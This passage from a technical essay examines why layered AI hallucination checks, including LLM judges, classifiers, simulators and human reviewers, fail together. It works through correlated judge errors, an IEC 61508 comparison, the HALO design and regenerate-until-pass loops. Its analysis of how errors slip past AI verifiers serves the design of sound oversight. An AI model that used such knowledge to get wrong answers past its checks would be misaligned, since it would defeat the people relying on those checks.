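The old manual is one shared cause of failure, because every check that compares an answer with it will pass 150 MW. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the general point that using different models doesn't prevent a common failure when they all read the same faulty evidence.

A check can miss an error if it relies on the same retrieved passages that caused the error, as probably happened in a nuclear project. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, describes a system that drafts safety reports for a small research reactor. One draft stated that the reactor used highly enriched uranium, when its fuel is low-enriched, because the search had returned general guidance written for other kinds of reactor. The system flags sentences that don't resemble any retrieved passage, but it compares them with that same guidance, so it probably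 missed the error. An optional second model judges only the flagged sentences, so it probably wouldn't have checked this one either.

An error in claim extraction can also make several checks fail at once. If the extraction step skips the sentence that gives the feeder's limit, neither the classifier nor the simulator receives a limit to test.

Similar models also make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that judged which of two answers was better. Their main group had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. The effective number of independent judges is

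n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

This number measures how much independent information the votes carry, not how accurate the majority is. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93% on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their three votes carried only as much independent information as 1.4 judges.

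Buying the second check from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 within one. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of AI judge. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a leading model and a small open model shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but a vote of all eleven leading and small open models was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three leading ones (91.5% versus 93.3%).

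None of these tests used hallucination detectors on a utility's documents, so the correlations there could be higher or lower. Correlated failure was a problem before language models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. Process engineers therefore count a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure with the other layers (Rausand, *System Reliability Theory*). Under this rule, two checkers that read the same manual count as one layer.

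### The comparison with IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that shuts down a machine before it overheats. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 requires an average probability of dangerous failure below 0.1. The limit falls by a factor of ten at each higher level, reaching 0.0001 at SIL 4.

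If every wrong answer counts as a demand on the checks, a single check that misses 20% doesn't reach SIL 1. Two checks with β = 0.3 miss 8%, which is numerically within the SIL 1 limit, but with β = 0.46 they fall just outside it. The 20% figure is optimistic for a strict threshold, since the detectors that Chegini and colleagues tested missed 44% to 65% of hallucinations when they could flag only 1% of good answers.

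The on-demand limits are meant for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions a day and makes dangerous errors in two of them. Checks that miss 8% of those errors would release a dangerous answer about every six days, or 0.0067 per hour. For functions in frequent use, SIL 1 allows fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, so the assistant's rate would be more than 600 times that limit.

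A more basic objection is that a measured miss rate is the wrong kind of evidence. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software failures are systematic: they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. For software, the standard therefore calls for increasingly rigorous development methods at each level, and a benchmark score doesn't show that developers used them. The beta factor also comes from hardware analysis. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a training workshop, includes common-cause factors in its calculations for random hardware failures.

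*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* replies that statistics still apply to software. A program may always fail on a given input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, expresses this as a sum over all possible demands x:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · F(x)

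Here P(x) is the probability that x is the next demand, and F(x) is 1 if the software fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. The result depends on who uses the software. Suppose a checker misses every error that comes from an outdated manual and 5% of all others. If outdated manuals cause 1% of one utility's errors and 10% of another's, the checker misses about 6% of errors at the first utility and 14.5% at the second.

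The reply justifies measuring failures on the utility's own questions rather than on benchmarks, which often favour difficult questions and rarely match the mix that operators ask. Zhao also cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, the number of errors found in testing doesn't show how often operators will encounter one.

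Even then, the comparison with SIL 1 is only rough. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard's figure measures how often a function is unavailable. A checker that runs normally but gives the wrong verdict is still available, so the figure would not count that error.

The standard's process requirements don't transfer easily to language models either. Khlaaf notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and that methods such as formal verification had no adequate equivalent for such models in 2023. A utility can avoid the problem by not claiming a SIL for its text checks and leaving the safety function to conventional protection, such as a relay that disconnects an overloaded line whatever the assistant recommends.

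### An order of checks for one answer

The table starts with the checks that need the fewest resources. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) also separates methods by whether they need known correct answers. Those that do, such as measuring calibration error, belong in regular audits because they can't run on a new answer.

| Check | Cost | What it can catch |
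|---|---|---|
| Compare each document's date with a log of network changes | a database lookup | outdated sources |
| Match numbers and units with the cited passage | fixed rules | miscopied figures |
| Run a source-checking classifier | one small model | unsupported claims |
| Sample further answers | several model calls | figures invented at random |
| Run a power flow | a solver and correct inputs | loads that break operating limits |
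| Ask an engineer | minutes of scarce time | missing context and wrong priorities |

If an answer must pass every check, the order of the checks affects the total compute but not which answers pass. Suppose a classifier takes 1 unit of compute and rejects 20% of answers, while a simulation takes 50 units and rejects 10%. Running the classifier first takes an average of 1 + 0.8 × 50 = 41 units per answer, compared with 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 50.9 units if the simulation runs first. False alarms add up in either order, so two checks that each independently reject 5% of good answers will together reject nearly 10%.

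The date check should stop the answer of 150 MW. If it doesn't, the next three checks will probably pass it, but the simulation will reject it if the network file is current. The date check and the simulation can also fail for the same reason. If the date check and the network file both rely on the same change log, and nobody logged the removal of the line, neither check will catch the error. A meter reading from the harbour would give the utility evidence independent of the log.

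### HALO

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) propose HALO, a layered design for business use, in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. Their employer, FlowX.AI, sells this kind of software. The system answers from approved documents and follows a fixed workflow. A language-model judge and a set of matching rules check each answer, and the system abstains if the scores are too low. It also logs every step and monitors quality over time. Unlike Grid-Mind, the layered power-system assistant described earlier, HALO doesn't include a physical simulation.

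The matching rules give an extracted value up to 1 point: 0.30 for an exact match with the source, 0.40 for appearing beside the right label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. An answer of 300 MW would score 0.30 against the old manual, while an answer of 150 MW would score 1.

Răduță and colleagues state that the share of errors that escape is the product of the layers' miss rates. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the judge shares some of the answering model's biases. Several of the layers also don't stop wrong answers. A log, for example, only helps people investigate an error afterwards.

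The paper's case study of an insurer uses invented figures for illustration. In it, HALO cuts the hallucination rate from 0.28 to 0.08 and raises correctness from 0.72 to 0.88, still below the insurer's target of 0.90.

The real test, on RAGTruth, covers only the rules and the judge. The rules alone had an AUROC of 0.640, and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.846. Averaging their scores gave 0.841, so adding the rules made the ranking slightly worse than using the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues report this and suggest using learned weights instead, or rejecting an answer if either check rejects it.

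On text written from structured records, the rules did no better than flagging every response would have, although the paper calls them a strong signal there. Their F1 was 0.776. The reported precision and recall imply that about 64% of those responses contained hallucinations, so flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.78.

### Regenerating until an answer passes

When the detector rejects an answer, many systems have the model write new ones until one passes. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are errors that the detector catches, and 10% are errors that it never catches. If the system withholds rejected answers, 10 of every 100 questions get a wrong answer. If it regenerates them instead, every question gets an answer, but 10 of every 70 answers that can pass are wrong, so about 14 of every 100 questions get a wrong answer.

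The effect is worse for questions the model can't answer, because each attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, as with the security planner's retries. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models answers that must pass several related checks. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that pass all k checks is the average of α^k, so the wrong answers that get through are mostly those with a high α. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong, assuming that half the answers are wrong at the start, the average α is 0.3, two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, and correct answers always pass.

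| Checks passed | Independent checks | Correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If some wrong answers pass every check, adding checks eventually stops reducing the error rate. If the checks also repeatedly reject some correct answers, adding more can eventually make the accepted answers worse. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The recommended remedy is to use a different kind of check, such as another source of evidence or a tool, instead of adding more of the same.

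### Human review

Reviewers add protection against missed errors only if they see answers that the automatic checks passed. Suppose the checks miss 8% of wrong answers. An engineer who reviews only flagged answers can't catch that 8%. If the engineer also releases one in ten of the flagged errors by mistake, the share of wrong answers released rises to 8% + 0.1 × 92%, or about 17%. An engineer who read every answer and missed 20% of the errors, independently of the checks, would reduce the 8% to 1.6%. But this takes far more time, and an engineer who consults the old manual would not be independent.

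Flagging answers also risks alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alarms when most of them are false. In the clinical example above, reviewers would see about four false alarms for every real hallucination. A reviewer's miss rate may therefore depend on the detector's threshold, and multiplying two rates measured separately would give too low a result.

Proposals for layered systems often rely on a human reviewer without measuring how well the reviewer performs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* suggests escalating disagreements to a person and treats that person as fallible, but doesn't estimate how often they err. Mandelli and colleagues send flagged sentences to people but don't report how many errors those people miss. Adams and Banerjee (2026), in *HemingwAI*, describe a defence contractor's checker that leaves the final decision to a person. They report that experts' judgements aligned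 closely with the tool's, and conclude that the tool can reduce analysts' workload. But agreement doesn't measure workload, and it can't reveal errors that the experts and the tool both missed.

A utility could measure its reviewers' performance by mixing known errors into their normal work. If the reviewers caught all 60 errors in such a test, the utility could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind. The test would need to keep the normal rate of false alarms, since reviewers who expect a test may be unusually careful.

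### Records for a regulator

US nuclear regulation shows what a layered system may have to document. To license a research reactor, an operator submits a safety report organized according to NUREG-1537, guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1996. The guidance predates language models, so it covers the report and not the software that drafts it. According to Mandelli and colleagues, reviewers must be able to trace each factual claim to its source, each quantity must have the same value throughout, and every section must cover its required topics.

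Their system drafted 47 sections and inserted 201 markers where the documents lacked required information. A comparison of numbers across sections found three conflicts. In one, two chapters gave different values for the reactor's power because one source quoted a limit from before an amendment. The comparison exposed the outdated document only because another document gave the current value.

Răduță and colleagues argue that HALO's logs would provide the evidence that auditors increasingly expect, citing rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Such logs can record which checks ran on an answer and which documents they used. To learn how many errors the checks miss together, an auditor would need a test of the whole system that includes errors that share a cause.
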